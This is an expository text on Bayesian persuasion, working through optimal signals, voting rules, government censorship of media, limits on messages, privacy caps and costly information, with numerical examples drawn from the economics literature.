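The second curve in the proof is an instance of a more general tool, which Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, developed as a way to verify that a signal is optimal. Suppose someone proposes a signal, and we can find a function p of quality with three properties:

- p is convex.
- p is at least as high as the sender's payoff at every quality.
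- The average of p over the prior equals what the sender gets from the proposed signal.

The signal is then optimal. Under any other signal, the sender's average payoff is at most the average of p over the expected qualities. Because p is convex, pooling cannot raise that average above the average of p over the prior.

In *The Persuasion Duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) interpret the prior as a producer's stock of raw materials, one for each quality, and p as a list of prices for them. The producer can blend the materials, and a blend of average quality m earns what the sender would get at m. A wholesaler offers to buy the whole stock at prices p. The producer accepts if no blend earns more than its ingredients would sell for, and the wholesaler looks for the cheapest offer the producer will accept. That offer costs exactly as much as the best blending plan earns. Prices have to be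 convex because otherwise the producer could blend materials and sell the result to the wholesaler for more than the ingredients.

The prices also show what an optimal signal looks like. It produces only expected qualities at which p equals the payoff, and p is a straight line over any interval that the signal pools. The later version, Dworczak and Kolotilin's *The Persuasion Duality* (2023), shows that suitable prices always exist if the payoff has a bounded slope, as G does when the density of thresholds is bounded. Without such a condition, they may not exist. For example, if voters said yes only when certain that the quality was 1, the sender would win with probability zero, but continuous prices that are high enough at 1 would have a positive average.

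### Electorates with two peaks

In a polarised electorate, the distribution of thresholds has two peaks, such as one for the government's supporters and another for its opponents. The payoff is then no longer S-shaped, and upper censorship may not be best. Suppose that 60 percent of voters have thresholds very close to 1/3 and 40 percent have thresholds very close to 2/3. We treat these as exactly 1/3 and 2/3 to keep the arithmetic simple. Quality is still spread evenly between 0 and 1.

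| What voters learn | Average yes vote |
|---|---|
| the exact quality | 53.3% |
| nothing | 60% |
| whether quality is above 1/3 | 66.7% |
| whether quality is above 2/3 | 73.3% |
| whether quality is between 1/12 and 7/12 | 80% |

The signal in the last row looks odd because it gives the worst proposals the better message. Voters who hear that the quality is between 1/12 and 7/12 expect 1/3, so the 60 percent vote yes. Voters who hear that it is outside that range, and so either very low or fairly high, expect 2/3, and everyone votes yes. The sender needs to pool the worst proposals with the good ones because a simple cutoff can't match both groups' thresholds. When quality is spread evenly, a cutoff always leaves two expected qualities that are 1/2 apart, while the thresholds are only 1/3 apart. With a cutoff at 2/3, voters who hear good news expect 5/6, which is more than anyone needs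 to vote yes.

The price test confirms that 80 percent is the most he can get. The straight line p(m) = 0.2 + 1.2m touches the payoff at 1/3 and 2/3, is above it everywhere else, and averages 0.8.

*Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that there is always a best signal that divides the scale of quality into intervals. In each interval, the signal reveals the quality, pools the interval into one expected quality, or pools it into two. Andreas Kleiner, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack independently reached a parallel result in 2021.

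The sender's average payoff is linear in H, and the possible distributions H form a convex set, so the payoff reaches its maximum at an extreme point. An extreme point is a distribution that is not a mixture of two others in the set. Suppose a signal pools an interval into three expected qualities. The sender could move a little probability from the middle one to the two outer ones, keeping the mean fixed, or do the reverse. Both changes are feasible if they are small enough, and the original distribution is an average of the two results, so it is not an extreme point. Because the payoff is linear, one of the changes does at least as well as the original.

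Arieli and colleagues also show that each of these signals is the only best one for some payoff, so none can be left out. However, if quality is spread evenly over an interval, a signal can pool it into two expected qualities only if they lie on either side of the midpoint and are no further apart than half the interval's length.

The sender can often produce the same pair in more than one way. In the example, he could give the better message to every proposal above 2/3 and to a random quarter of those below. Voters would again expect 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Better proposals would then be more likely to get the better message, and Arieli and colleagues show that the sender can always find a best signal with this property. In some settings he may have to use such a signal. For instance, a bank might sue a rating agency that rated it below a riskier competitor.

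### Governments that censor the media

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk apply their result to a government that wants citizens' support. Each media outlet approves of the government if the government's quality meets the outlet's standard, and criticises it otherwise. The government can ban outlets, but must choose which ones before anybody knows its quality. If it could choose after learning its quality, citizens would assume the worst whenever it banned an outlet, and its quality would be revealed.

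If there is an outlet for every possible standard and the distribution of thresholds has a single peak, the government should ban every outlet whose standard is above a cutoff. With the triangular thresholds, it allows only outlets with standards below 0.227. When all of these approve, citizens conclude that quality is above 0.227, and 70 percent of them support the government. This policy produces upper censorship, which is the best signal of any kind, so the government could not do better by running its own outlet or by combining the outlets' reports.

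Kolotilin and colleagues also consider a government that cares about citizens' welfare as well as their support, giving citizens' gains a weight ρ in its payoff. At ρ = 1, the government values one unit of welfare as much as one supporter, and the cutoff in the example rises from 0.227 to about 0.316. Upper censorship is best for every ρ and every prior if and only if the density of thresholds is log-concave (its logarithm is a concave function), as the triangular and normal densities are. If thresholds are exponentially distributed, the government should either ban every outlet or allow all of them, depending on ρ. The exponential distribution is the only one for which this holds for every prior.

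With only a few outlets, the government has fewer ways to shape what citizens learn. For example, two outlets with standards of 1/3 and 2/3 divide quality into three ranges. Banning one outlet merges two neighbouring ranges, so the government can never merge the top and the bottom while leaving the middle separate. With the triangular thresholds, it gets 50 percent support if it allows both outlets or neither, 46.3 percent if it bans the lenient one and 53.7 percent if it bans the strict one. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) proves that if thresholds have a single peak, it is always best to ban the outlets with the highest standards, however few outlets there are.

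If the government bans the strict outlet, it loses some determined opponents whom that outlet's approval would have won over, but it gains moderates whenever the quality is in the middle range. Moderates are more numerous when thresholds have a single peak. The government's average support would rise by a further 0.1 points if it also forced the lenient outlet to approve in about 12 percent of the cases, chosen at random, where it would have criticised.

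In a polarised society, the government may ban even its friendliest outlets. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk assume that there is an outlet for every standard, that the government's payoff is concave at both ends and convex in the middle, and that quality varies widely enough. Under these assumptions, the government either bans every outlet or allows only one, with a moderate standard. In the electorate with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, the best set of bans leaves only the outlet with a standard of 2/3, which gives the government 73.3 percent support. Supporters stay loyal when that outlet criticises the government, because they still expect a quality of 1/3. Criticism from a friendlier outlet would reveal that the quality was very low.

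To get 80 percent, the government has to do more than ban outlets. It could force its one outlet to approve in a quarter of the cases where it would have criticised. Or it could let citizens learn only whether two outlets, with standards of 1/12 and 7/12, agree. They disagree when the quality is between the two standards, so this gives the same signal as the last row of the table.

### From vote share to winning

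A sender who wants to win still has to persuade only the marginal voter, and if he knows the distribution of thresholds exactly, he knows her threshold too. With the triangular thresholds and a two-thirds rule, her threshold is about 0.592. His best signal pools all proposals above 0.184, whose average equals her threshold, and wins 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the vote-seeking signal. Under simple majority, the proposal passes without any information, whereas the vote-seeking signal would lose 23 percent of the time.

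The sender seldom knows exactly who the marginal voter is. Sun and colleagues assume that each voter's threshold is an independent draw from a known distribution G and that only the voter sees it. At an expected quality of m, the sender wins if the marginal voter's threshold is at most m. The probability of this is also a distribution function, and the same method applies to it. For three voters with triangular thresholds and simple majority, the probability is 3G(m)² − 2G(m)³. The sender should reveal qualities below about 0.226 and pool the rest, which wins 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if he reveals everything or nothing. With more voters, the marginal threshold gets closer to 0.5, he needs less evidence to reach it, and his chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

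A two-peaked distribution of voter thresholds matters much less to a sender who wants to win than to one who wants the most votes. Sun and colleagues prove that the marginal voter's threshold has a single-peaked density when the electorate is large enough, whatever the shape of the distribution of individual thresholds. In the polarised example, the marginal voter is almost certainly a supporter under simple majority and an opponent under a two-thirds rule. Under the two-thirds rule, a sender who wants to win should pool every proposal above 1/3 and will win two thirds of the time. The signal that gets the most votes would win only half the time.

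### Senders who care about the voters

In Sun and colleagues' model, the sender may not want every proposal to pass. He may have a minimum quality of his own, care about the voters' payoffs, or give some weight to both. A sender who cares about voters doesn't know their thresholds, but the marginal voter's threshold is evidence about the others'. If she is hard to please, the others probably are too.

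Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5, so that some voters always support the proposal and some never do. Quality is still spread evenly between 0 and 1. The electorate is large, the rule requires two thirds of the vote, and the sender is a planner who wants to maximise the average voter's payoff. If the marginal voter's threshold is x, two thirds of voters have thresholds below x, with an average of (x − 0.5)/2, and one third have thresholds above it, with an average of (x + 1.5)/2. The overall average is

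φ(x) = x/2 + 1/12.

The planner wants the proposal to pass if its quality is at least φ(x), and the marginal voter wants it to pass if its quality is at least x. These thresholds are equal only at x = 1/6. The planner's threshold is lower than the marginal voter's when x is above 1/6 and higher when x is below 1/6.

Sun and colleagues' single-crossing condition is that φ(x) crosses x at most once, from above. It holds if the sender cares mostly about his own interests. It also holds for every sender and every voting rule if the logarithms of both G and 1 − G are strictly concave, which is true of most commonly used distributions. If the condition holds and the election is large enough, the best signal is what they call interval revelation. The sender reveals qualities between two bounds, sends one message for all qualities above the upper bound, and sends another for all those below the lower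 bound.

The crossing point explains why the sender reveals middle qualities and pools extreme ones. When the quality is above it, he wants voters to think the quality is higher than it is, and when the quality is below it, he wants them to think it is lower. A message that mixed the two sides would move voters' expectations the wrong way on both, so he keeps the sides apart. At the crossing point he and the marginal voter agree, so he has no reason to hide the quality. On the upper side his payoff is S-shaped and upper censorship is best, and the same reasoning holds in reverse on the lower side. How far he extends each pool depends on the same trade-off as before, between covering more proposals and keeping the message convincing. A sender who always wants the proposal to pass has no lower pool, so his best signal is ordinary upper censorship.

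In the planner's example, the marginal voter's threshold is close to 5/6 in a large electorate, and the average voter's is 1/2. As the electorate grows, the planner's best signal approaches one that reveals qualities between 1/6 and 2/3. Proposals above 2/3 have an average quality of 5/6, just enough to win.

| Proposals that pass | Average gain per voter |
|---|---|
| quality above 5/6 (voters know everything) | 0.069 |
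| quality above 2/3 (planner's best signal) | 0.111 |
| quality above 1/2 (planner's ideal) | 0.125 |

The planner can't reach his ideal, since proposals above 1/2 have an average quality of only 0.75, which would not persuade the marginal voter.

Under simple majority, the marginal voter's threshold would be close to 0.5, the same as the average, and the planner could get the full 0.125 by announcing only whether the quality was above 1/2. Revealing everything would do as well in a large electorate. Requiring more votes therefore lowers the lower bound of what he reveals from 1/2 to 1/6 and raises the upper bound from 1/2 to 2/3. For a sender who cares only about himself, a stricter rule can only raise both bounds or leave them unchanged, because it makes the marginal voter harder to persuade. A stricter rule also changes the planner's own views. If a proposal needs two thirds of the vote,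 a marginal threshold of x means that two thirds of voters, rather than half, have thresholds below x. He infers that voters like the proposal better, so he is more willing to see it pass.

### Several senders at once

Campaigns usually have at least two sides. In Sun and colleagues' model, several senders choose signals at the same time, and voters see all the messages. Each sender can add information but can't hide what the others reveal. So revealing everything is always an equilibrium if at least two senders do it, because none of them can change anything by holding back alone. Sun and colleagues therefore focus on the least informative equilibrium, since no sender would prefer a more informative one.

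To find it, one works out which interval each sender would reveal alone. If the single-crossing condition holds for every sender, along with a further mild condition, the senders together reveal everything from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, including any gap between their intervals. At a quality in the gap, one sender wants voters to think the quality is higher than it is and another wants them to think it is lower, so any vagueness hurts one of them, and he reveals the true quality.

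Suppose the planner facing a two-thirds rule is joined by an opponent who always wants the proposal to fail. In a large electorate, the opponent alone would reveal almost nothing, since the proposal would fail if voters knew only the prior. Together they fully reveal every proposal above 1/6. The planner would like to pool proposals between 2/3 and 5/6 with better ones, but the opponent reveals them. The average gain per voter falls from 0.111 to 0.069, the same as if voters knew everything.

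If one sender is keener on the proposal than the marginal voter at every quality, and another is less keen at every quality, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. In the triangular example, suppose two partisans care about vote share. The advocate alone gets a yes vote of 55 percent, and the opponent alone holds it to 45 percent by pooling everything below 0.773 and revealing the rest. When they compete, the yes vote is 50 percent, because either can guarantee that result by revealing everything.

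Sun and colleagues apply this to two media outlets with opposite loyalties. Competition between them leads to full disclosure, which gives the average voter 0.069 under the two-thirds rule in the example. A planner could have given her 0.111, so full disclosure is not the best outcome for voters here, though many studies of the media take it to be. The loss would disappear under simple majority, where the marginal voter and the average voter want the same thing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the voting rule has to align the marginal voter's interests with the average voter's, and that making the media more informative is not enough.

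## Limits on the number of messages and on the beliefs they can produce

The senders in earlier sections could choose any signal. In practice, a loan officer may have to report in the bank's fixed grades, a health department may have to protect patients' privacy, and an investigation may cost more than it is worth. Such a restriction can never raise the sender's payoff, because he could have chosen a signal that satisfies it without being required to. Its effect on voters depends on which posteriors it rules out.

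### Too few messages

Voters A, B and C, who each want the proposal in only one of three equally likely states, always pass it when the sender can use three messages. With only two messages, they pass it at most 70 percent of the time.

A voter votes yes only if she gives her own state a probability of at least 10/21. To see why the limit holds, suppose the proposal passed after both messages. Any two majorities of three voters share a member, so some voter would give her own state at least 10/21 both times. This is impossible because her beliefs must average to the prior of 1/3, so only one message can win. After that message, two voters each give their own state at least 10/21, so those two states together have a probability of at least 20/21. Their prior probability is 2/3, so by Bayes plausibility the winning message can occur with probability at most (2/3) ÷ (20/21) = 0.7.

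The sender reaches this limit by recommending the proposal whenever the state is a or b, and a tenth of the time when it is c. Voters A and B now break even on average, whereas with three messages they each lost 0.3. Voter C's average loss grows from 0.3 to 0.63, because the sender no longer needs her vote. The first half of the proof, which shows that at most one of two messages can win, works for any majority vote in which nobody would vote yes based on the prior alone.

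*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) solves the general problem of a sender with a fixed number of messages. With two messages, the posteriors and the prior lie on one line. The sender can therefore treat each line through the prior as a problem with two states, draw the concave closure along it, and pick the best line. With three messages, the sender does the same with planes through the prior.

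They also limit how much one more message can be worth. Measure the sender's payoff so that his worst outcome is 0, and let V(M) be his best payoff with M messages. Take the best signal with M + 1 messages and merge two of them. The other M − 1 messages bring him what they did before, and the merged one brings at least 0. There are (M + 1)M/2 pairs he could merge, and any given message stays out of the merger in M(M − 1)/2 of those cases. Averaging over all the pairs gives

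V(M) ≥ V(M + 1) × (M − 1) ÷ (M + 1).

Going from three messages to two therefore reduces the sender's payoff by at most two thirds, and going from ten to nine reduces it by at most a fifth. In the three-voter example, going from three to two reduced it by 30 percent.

Removing one message can reduce the sender's chance of success by the full two thirds. Suppose a council can fund one of four projects or none, and exactly one project is good. The projects have prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the good one, and the council funds a project only if it is at least 90 percent sure that project is good. The sender wants the council to fund any project. With three messages, he names one of the three likelier projects, and spreads the cases where the fourth is good evenly among them. Each message leaves the council exactly 90 percent sure, so it always funds something. With two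 messages, only one can persuade. If both did, the council would always fund one of two projects and be right at least 90 percent of the time, but any two projects have a combined prior of at most 0.6. The council therefore funds something only a third of the time. Whenever it funds a project, it is indifferent between doing so and funding nothing, so the limit neither helps nor hurts it.

More generally, Aybas and Turkel show that such a sender should use his messages for the most likely states. With five projects whose prior probabilities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, he succeeds 39 percent of the time with two messages, 67 percent with three and always with four. The second message adds 39 percentage points and the third adds only 28, because he has turned to less likely projects. The fourth adds 33 because he no longer needs an unfavourable message.

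A limit on messages matters less when thresholds lie along a continuum. In the example with triangular thresholds, the best signal reveals every quality below 0.227, which takes infinitely many messages, and wins 55 percent of the vote. With two messages, the best signal reveals only whether quality is above 0.211 and wins 54.8 percent. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) studies such limits when only the expected state matters, and finds that the sender gains most from detail where his payoff curves upwards most sharply.

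*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that, under a message limit, even finding a signal whose payoff is within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so no fast method works for all problems with many states and actions unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

Some receivers need more than one message per action. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) considers a receiver who judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose a voter looks only at the worst half of outcomes and votes yes if they average at least 0. One message tells her that voting yes carries a 25 percent chance of losing 1 and a 75 percent chance of gaining 1. Another tells her that it carries a 40 percent chance of losing 1 and a 60 percent chance of gaining 4. The worst half averages 0 in both cases, so she votes yes after either message. If the sender merges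 the two messages in equal parts, the worst half averages a loss of 0.3 and she votes no. Chen shows that the sender never needs more messages than the number of actions times the number of states.

### Many proposals and little time

A sender with many proposals can partly overcome a limit on messages by using one message to cover several proposals. In an example from *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017), a firm wants investors to fund as many of its projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one returns 1 and a bad one loses 7, so investors need to be at least 7/8 sure that a project is good before they fund it. With no limit on messages, the firm gets 4/7 of its projects funded, or about 57 percent.

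Now suppose it can send only one two-valued message for every two projects. If it ignores half of the projects and presents the rest as before, it gets 2/7 of all projects funded. It does better to send one shared message about each pair. This message is always favourable when both projects are good, favourable a sixth of the time when exactly one is, and never favourable when neither is. The favourable message occurs a third of the time and leaves the investors 7/8 sure that each project is good, so they fund both.

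The firm can approach 51.9 percent by linking a very large number of projects. Le Treust and Tomala prove that this is the limit, and that it depends only on how much information the messages can carry. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The messages can carry half a bit per project, so the investors' remaining uncertainty must average at least half a bit. The best signal produces beliefs of 7/8 and about 0.095. Without the limit on messages, the lower belief would have been 0.

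Noise hurts a single project more. If a two-valued message arrives wrong a quarter of the time, neither value can be more than three times as likely in one state as in the other, so the investors' belief never rises above 3/4 and they never fund a lone project. If the firm has many projects and may send one noisy message per project, it can approach 29.8 percent by coding the messages jointly.

### A cap on how strong a message can be

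The noisy message is an example of a cap on likelihood ratios. Suppose that no message may be more than L times as likely in one state as in the other. The posterior odds must then lie between the prior odds divided by L and the prior odds multiplied by L. In terms of beliefs, a prior p can move only within the interval from

p ÷ (p + L(1 − p)) to Lp ÷ (Lp + 1 − p).

Conversely, a message that produces a belief in this interval satisfies the cap. The sender therefore takes the concave closure over this interval alone. If the marginal voter's threshold t is above the prior p and inside the interval, the sender's best signal produces either t or the lowest possible belief, l, and he wins with probability (p − l) ÷ (t − l). If t is above the interval, he never wins.

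In the three-type electorate, whose marginal voter has a threshold of 0.5 under a simple majority and 0.8 under a two-thirds rule, the cap has these effects at a prior of 0.3:

| Cap L | Lowest belief | Highest belief | Wins by simple majority | Wins by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.462 | never | never |
| 7/3 | 0.155 | 0.5 | 42% | never |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.632 | 50.4% | never |
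| 10 | 0.041 | 0.811 | 56.4% | 34.1% |
| none | 0 | 1 | 60% | 37.5% |

The sender's chance of success jumps from 0 to 42 percent when L reaches 7/3, the ratio that the voter with a threshold of 0.5 needs. Above that, the cap restricts only the unfavourable message. With L = 4, the favourable message has a ratio of 7/3, which is within the cap, but the unfavourable message cannot prove that the proposal is bad. It is sent for 16 percent of good proposals. Without a cap, all good proposals would pass, and bad proposals would pass 43 percent of the time instead of 36 percent.

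Whenever the sender targets the marginal voter, the proposal passes at a belief equal to her threshold, tₖ. If it passes with probability P, a voter with threshold t gains P(tₖ − t) on average, in the units used earlier. A cap lowers P, so it hurts voters who are keener on the proposal than the marginal voter and helps those who are less keen. With L = 4 and a simple majority, the gain of a voter with a threshold of 0.4 falls from 0.06 to 0.05, and the loss of a voter with a threshold of 0.8 shrinks from 0.18 to 0.15. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal never passes with the cap, so the voters with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 lose their gains of 0.15 and 0.11, and no voter benefits.

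A cap can make a proposal more likely to pass when the sender maximizes his average vote share. Without a cap, the sender does best in this electorate by aiming for a belief of 0.8, and the proposal passes by simple majority 37.5 percent of the time. With L = 4, he cannot produce a belief of 0.8 and aims for 0.5 instead. His average vote share falls from 37.5 to 30.2 percent, but the proposal passes 50.4 percent of the time.

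Privacy rules impose caps of this kind. Under differential privacy, a widely used standard for publishing statistics, changing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that the rule sets. *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to a sender. If the state is a single yes-or-no fact about one person, the rule caps the likelihood ratio at L = e^ε, so a cap of 4 means an ε of about 1.39. If the state is a whole database, the cap applies between databases that differ in one record. If every combination of records is possible, databases that differ in ten records can have likelihood ratios of up to L¹⁰, so a report can reveal much more about a town than about any of its residents.

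In their example, a platform wants an advertiser to pay to show an ad to a web user. The advertiser buys if it believes the chance that the user is a likely customer is at least 0.5, and the prior is just under 0.475. Without a privacy rule, the platform sells 95 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1, the highest belief it can produce is just short of 0.5, so it never sells. A common relaxation of the rule lets probabilities exceed the cap by a small total amount, δ. With a slightly tighter ε of 0.095 and a δ of 0.01, the platform sells 54 percent of the time.

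### Rules for every message and rules on average

The strict privacy rule applies to every message, but the relaxed one limits an average over messages. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2020) compare these two kinds of rule in general in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*. An ex post constraint requires some function of the posterior to stay below a limit after every message, while an ex ante constraint requires only the function's average over messages to stay below the limit.

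Suppose a rule says that the voters' belief may move by at most 0.2 from the prior of 0.3. If the rule applies to every message, posteriors must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The sender then wins half the time under a simple majority and never under the two-thirds rule. If the rule instead limits only the average squared movement, to 0.04, he still wins half the time under a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, he can now win 13.8 percent of the time by occasionally raising the belief to 0.8 and otherwise lowering it to 0.22.

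Some rules that apply only on average have no effect. In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, the prior is 0.5 and the sender's payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at certainty. A rule that the belief may not exceed 0.55 on average changes nothing, because the average belief is always 0.5, and full disclosure gives the sender 0.5. If every posterior has to respect the limit, the sender gets only 0.09. The ratio between the two payoffs grows without bound as the limit approaches the prior. Babichenko and colleagues bound this ratio for payoffs that are not too far from concave, such as the revenue from an advertising auction. Their condition fails for a sender who gets nothing until a voter's belief reaches a threshold.

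The two kinds of constraint also differ in how many messages a best signal may need. With N states and any number of ex post constraints, N messages are enough, as they are without constraints. Each ex ante constraint can raise the number needed by one.

Carathéodory's theorem explains the difference. In a space with d dimensions, any average of points is also an average of at most d + 1 of them. A belief over N states has N − 1 independent coordinates. An ex post constraint rules out some beliefs but doesn't change the number of coordinates. With K ex ante constraints, the sender must also keep track of K averages. Each posterior then has N − 1 coordinates for the belief, K for the constraints and one for the sender's payoff, or N + K in total, so by the theorem at most N + K + 1 points are needed. The best signal lies on the upper boundary of the set of averages, which removes a dimension,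 so N + K points are enough.

In *Constrained Information Design*, Doval and Skreta (2018) prove that a sender facing N states and K constraints needs at most N + K messages, extending a result of Le Treust and Tomala for a single constraint. Inequality constraints count only if they bind. The journal version puts the result more simply, saying that each constraint acts like an additional state. Babichenko and colleagues show that a sender may need all N + K messages. In their example, the sender likes K beliefs best, and each constraint limits how often he can produce one of them. He produces each of these beliefs as often as he may and reveals the state the rest of the time, which takes N more messages.

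The vote-seeking sender who had to win at least half of the time already needed an extra message, since his best signal produced the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The Lagrangian replaces his constraint with a bonus of λ whenever the proposal passes, so he gets 0.6 + λ at a belief of 0.5 and 1 + λ at 0.8. If λ is below 1/15, he prefers the posteriors 0 and 0.8, and if it is above, he prefers 0 and 0.5. At exactly 1/15, all three points lie on one straight piece of the concave closure, so he is willing to use all three beliefs.

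The problem with the bonus is an ordinary problem with two states, so two messages are enough to solve it, but they may not be enough to satisfy the constraint. Doval and Skreta explain that the multiplier λ is part of the solution, and that at its correct value the sender has several best signals, some of which may break the constraint. Here, the signal with posteriors 0 and 0.8 wins only 37.5 percent of the time, less than the constraint requires. The signal with posteriors 0 and 0.5 wins 60 percent of the time, more than required, and gives up votes to do it. Only a mixture of the two, which uses three messages, wins exactly half of the time. The multiplier also measures how much the constraint reduces the vote share, which falls by 1/15 of a point for each extra percentage point of required winning chance.

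The Lagrange multiplier on the constraint depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.45, the sender wins 56 percent of the time with posteriors 0 and 0.8, so the constraint does not bind and the multiplier is 0. One graph therefore no longer gives the solution at every prior, as it would without constraints. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) contrasts constraints on averages with a class of restrictions that preserve many convenient properties of the unrestricted problem.

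The extra message is not always needed. Many rules cap the average of a convex function of beliefs, such as their squared movement. Merging two messages never raises that average, so a sender facing one voter can still merge messages that lead to the same action, and two messages are enough for a yes-or-no decision.

### A minimum or a maximum amount of information

With two states, the cap is a familiar restriction. Under a cap of L = 4, the sender can do exactly what he could by blurring the result of a test that is right 80 percent of the time, because that test produces the two most extreme beliefs the cap allows. To win 50.4 percent of the time, he reports a favourable result after every positive test and after a fifth of the negative ones.

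A minimum can take away the sender's option of saying nothing. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the marginal voter's threshold is 0.5, so the proposal would pass without any information. A law now requires the sender to publish the result of a test that is right 80 percent of the time. The test is positive 56 percent of the time and raises the belief to 0.86. A negative result lowers the belief to 0.27, and the proposal would fail if the sender added nothing. He does best to add information that splits the belief of 0.27 into beliefs of 0 and 0.5. He then wins 80 percent of the time instead of always. The marginal voter's average gain doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so a minimum, unlike a cap, can help the voter whom the sender has to persuade.

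*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) studies both a minimum and a maximum on how informative the signal can be, when quality lies on a scale and only the expected quality matters. One signal is more informative than another if it spreads expected qualities more widely around the same mean. If the sender's payoff is S-shaped, he reveals as much as the maximum allows about qualities below a cutoff. Above the cutoff he pools qualities, except at the top, where he reveals only what the minimum requires. A stricter minimum raises the cutoff, so he also discloses more about low qualities.

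Suppose, in the example with triangular thresholds, that the sender must at least announce whether quality is above 0.5. He can then no longer send the same message for proposals between 0.227, his old cutoff, and 0.5 as for better ones. His payoff curves upwards below 0.5, so he does best to reveal those qualities exactly, which is more than the rule requires. His average vote falls from 55 to 52.1 percent.

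The average voter has a threshold of 0.5. If the proposal needs a simple majority, it now passes only when quality is above 0.5, and her average gain rises from 0.088 to 0.125, the maximum possible. A stricter minimum can lower her gain. Under a two-thirds rule, the announcement also gives her 0.125, but if the sender had to reveal everything, the marginal voter would block proposals with qualities between 0.5 and 0.592, and her average gain would fall to 0.121.

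### When information costs money

A sender may also reveal less information because evidence is costly to produce. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that a signal's cost is proportional to the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured for instance by entropy. They measure the reduction from a fixed reference belief, so a drug trial costs the same whatever people believed beforehand. The sender can then subtract a cost from his payoff at each posterior and draw the concave closure as usual. This subtraction is impossible for some cost functions, such as the sum of a test's accuracies in the two states.

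In their version of the courtroom example, a moderate cost of investigation moves the posterior probabilities of guilt from 0 and 0.5 to 0.15 and 0.5. The prosecutor convicts 43 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent, and some guilty defendants now go free because proving innocence conclusively is too costly. His old investigation would cost him 0.51 and leave a net payoff of 0.09, while the new one costs 0.17 and leaves 0.26. If investigations cost five times as much, he does not investigate.

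Such a cost resembles the limit on average information in Le Treust and Tomala's model, where the sender acts as if each unit of information had a cost. Under the limit, this per-unit cost is determined by the solution instead of being set in advance, which is why only the limit can require an extra message.

A higher cost always hurts the sender, even if we ignore the money he spends. The judge in the example is no worse off, since she was indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicted. With several voters, the cost, like a cap, makes the proposal pass less often and hurts only the voters who favor it more than the marginal voter does.

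In other problems, costly information may hurt or help the receiver. She loses if she and the sender want the same thing, because the cost leads him to tell her less. Gentzkow and Kamenica also construct an example in which she gains. The receiver faces two questions and cares mostly about one of them. When information is free, the sender fully answers only the other one. When it is costly, he gives less information about that question and adds a little about the one she mostly cares about.

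## Limits on how concentrated the signal can be

The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with a belief of exactly 0.5 about 60 percent of the time. A regulator might forbid reports that concentrate beliefs so tightly at the threshold, or noise might make such precision impossible. A density cap is a simple way to model both. The posterior belief must have a density h(μ) that never exceeds a number M, so it can't take any exact value with positive probability. The probability that the belief falls in a given band is then at most M times the band's width. With M = 10, for example, the belief can lie between 0.50 and 0.51 at most 10 percent of the time.

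A density cap allows every belief but limits how much probability the sender can concentrate around any one of them, whereas the ex post constraints of Babichenko and colleagues rule out some beliefs altogether. A theorem published in the 1950s solves the capped problem. The voting examples below are new calculations that apply this theorem, and the closest published models of persuasion limit something other than density.

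### A linear programme with an all-or-nothing solution

Write p for the prior and v(μ) for the sender's payoff at belief μ. The sender chooses h to maximize

∫ v(μ) h(μ) dμ,

subject to 0 ≤ h(μ) ≤ M, ∫ h(μ) dμ = 1 and ∫ μ h(μ) dμ = p.

The last condition is Bayes plausibility. The objective and the conditions are linear in h, so this is a linear programme with one variable for each belief.

Suppose we can find a straight line ℓ(μ) = a + bμ and a density that meets the conditions, equals M wherever v is above the line, and equals 0 wherever v is below it. That density is optimal. Every density that meets the conditions has mean p, so the average height of the line under it is ℓ(p). Ranking densities by their average of v is therefore the same as ranking them by their average of v − ℓ. The proposed density puts as much probability as the cap allows where v − ℓ is positive, and none where it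 is negative, so no other density can do better. The sender's payoff is

ℓ(p) + M × (the area between v and the line where v is above it).

For any other line, this expression is an upper bound on what he can get, so the best line is the one that makes it smallest. As M grows, any area left above the line adds more to the bound, and the best line rises until it lies on or above v everywhere. Its height at the prior is then the height of the concave closure. The formula also implies diminishing returns to M, because each line's bound is linear in M and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

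The same solution appears in several other fields. In statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that a researcher detects as many real effects as possible, for a fixed rate of false alarms, by declaring an effect when the data are sufficiently more likely with an effect than without one. *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson* (Dantzig and Wald, 1951) treats a version with any number of side conditions, in which one chooses a set to maximize one integral while holding others fixed. Here the set contains the beliefs at which the density is at the cap. Its length must be 1/M, and the integral of μ over it must be p/M. The constants a and b of the line enforce these conditions. Dantzig and Wald proved that a best set exists whenever any set meets the conditions, and that, under a mild restriction, every best set has this form.

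Bayes plausibility tilts the line. Without this constraint, the line would be horizontal, a case mathematicians call the bathtub principle. According to *Stability of optimal shapes and convergence of thresholding algorithms* (2023), the best way to spread a limited total is to fill the region where the payoff exceeds some level and leave the rest empty.

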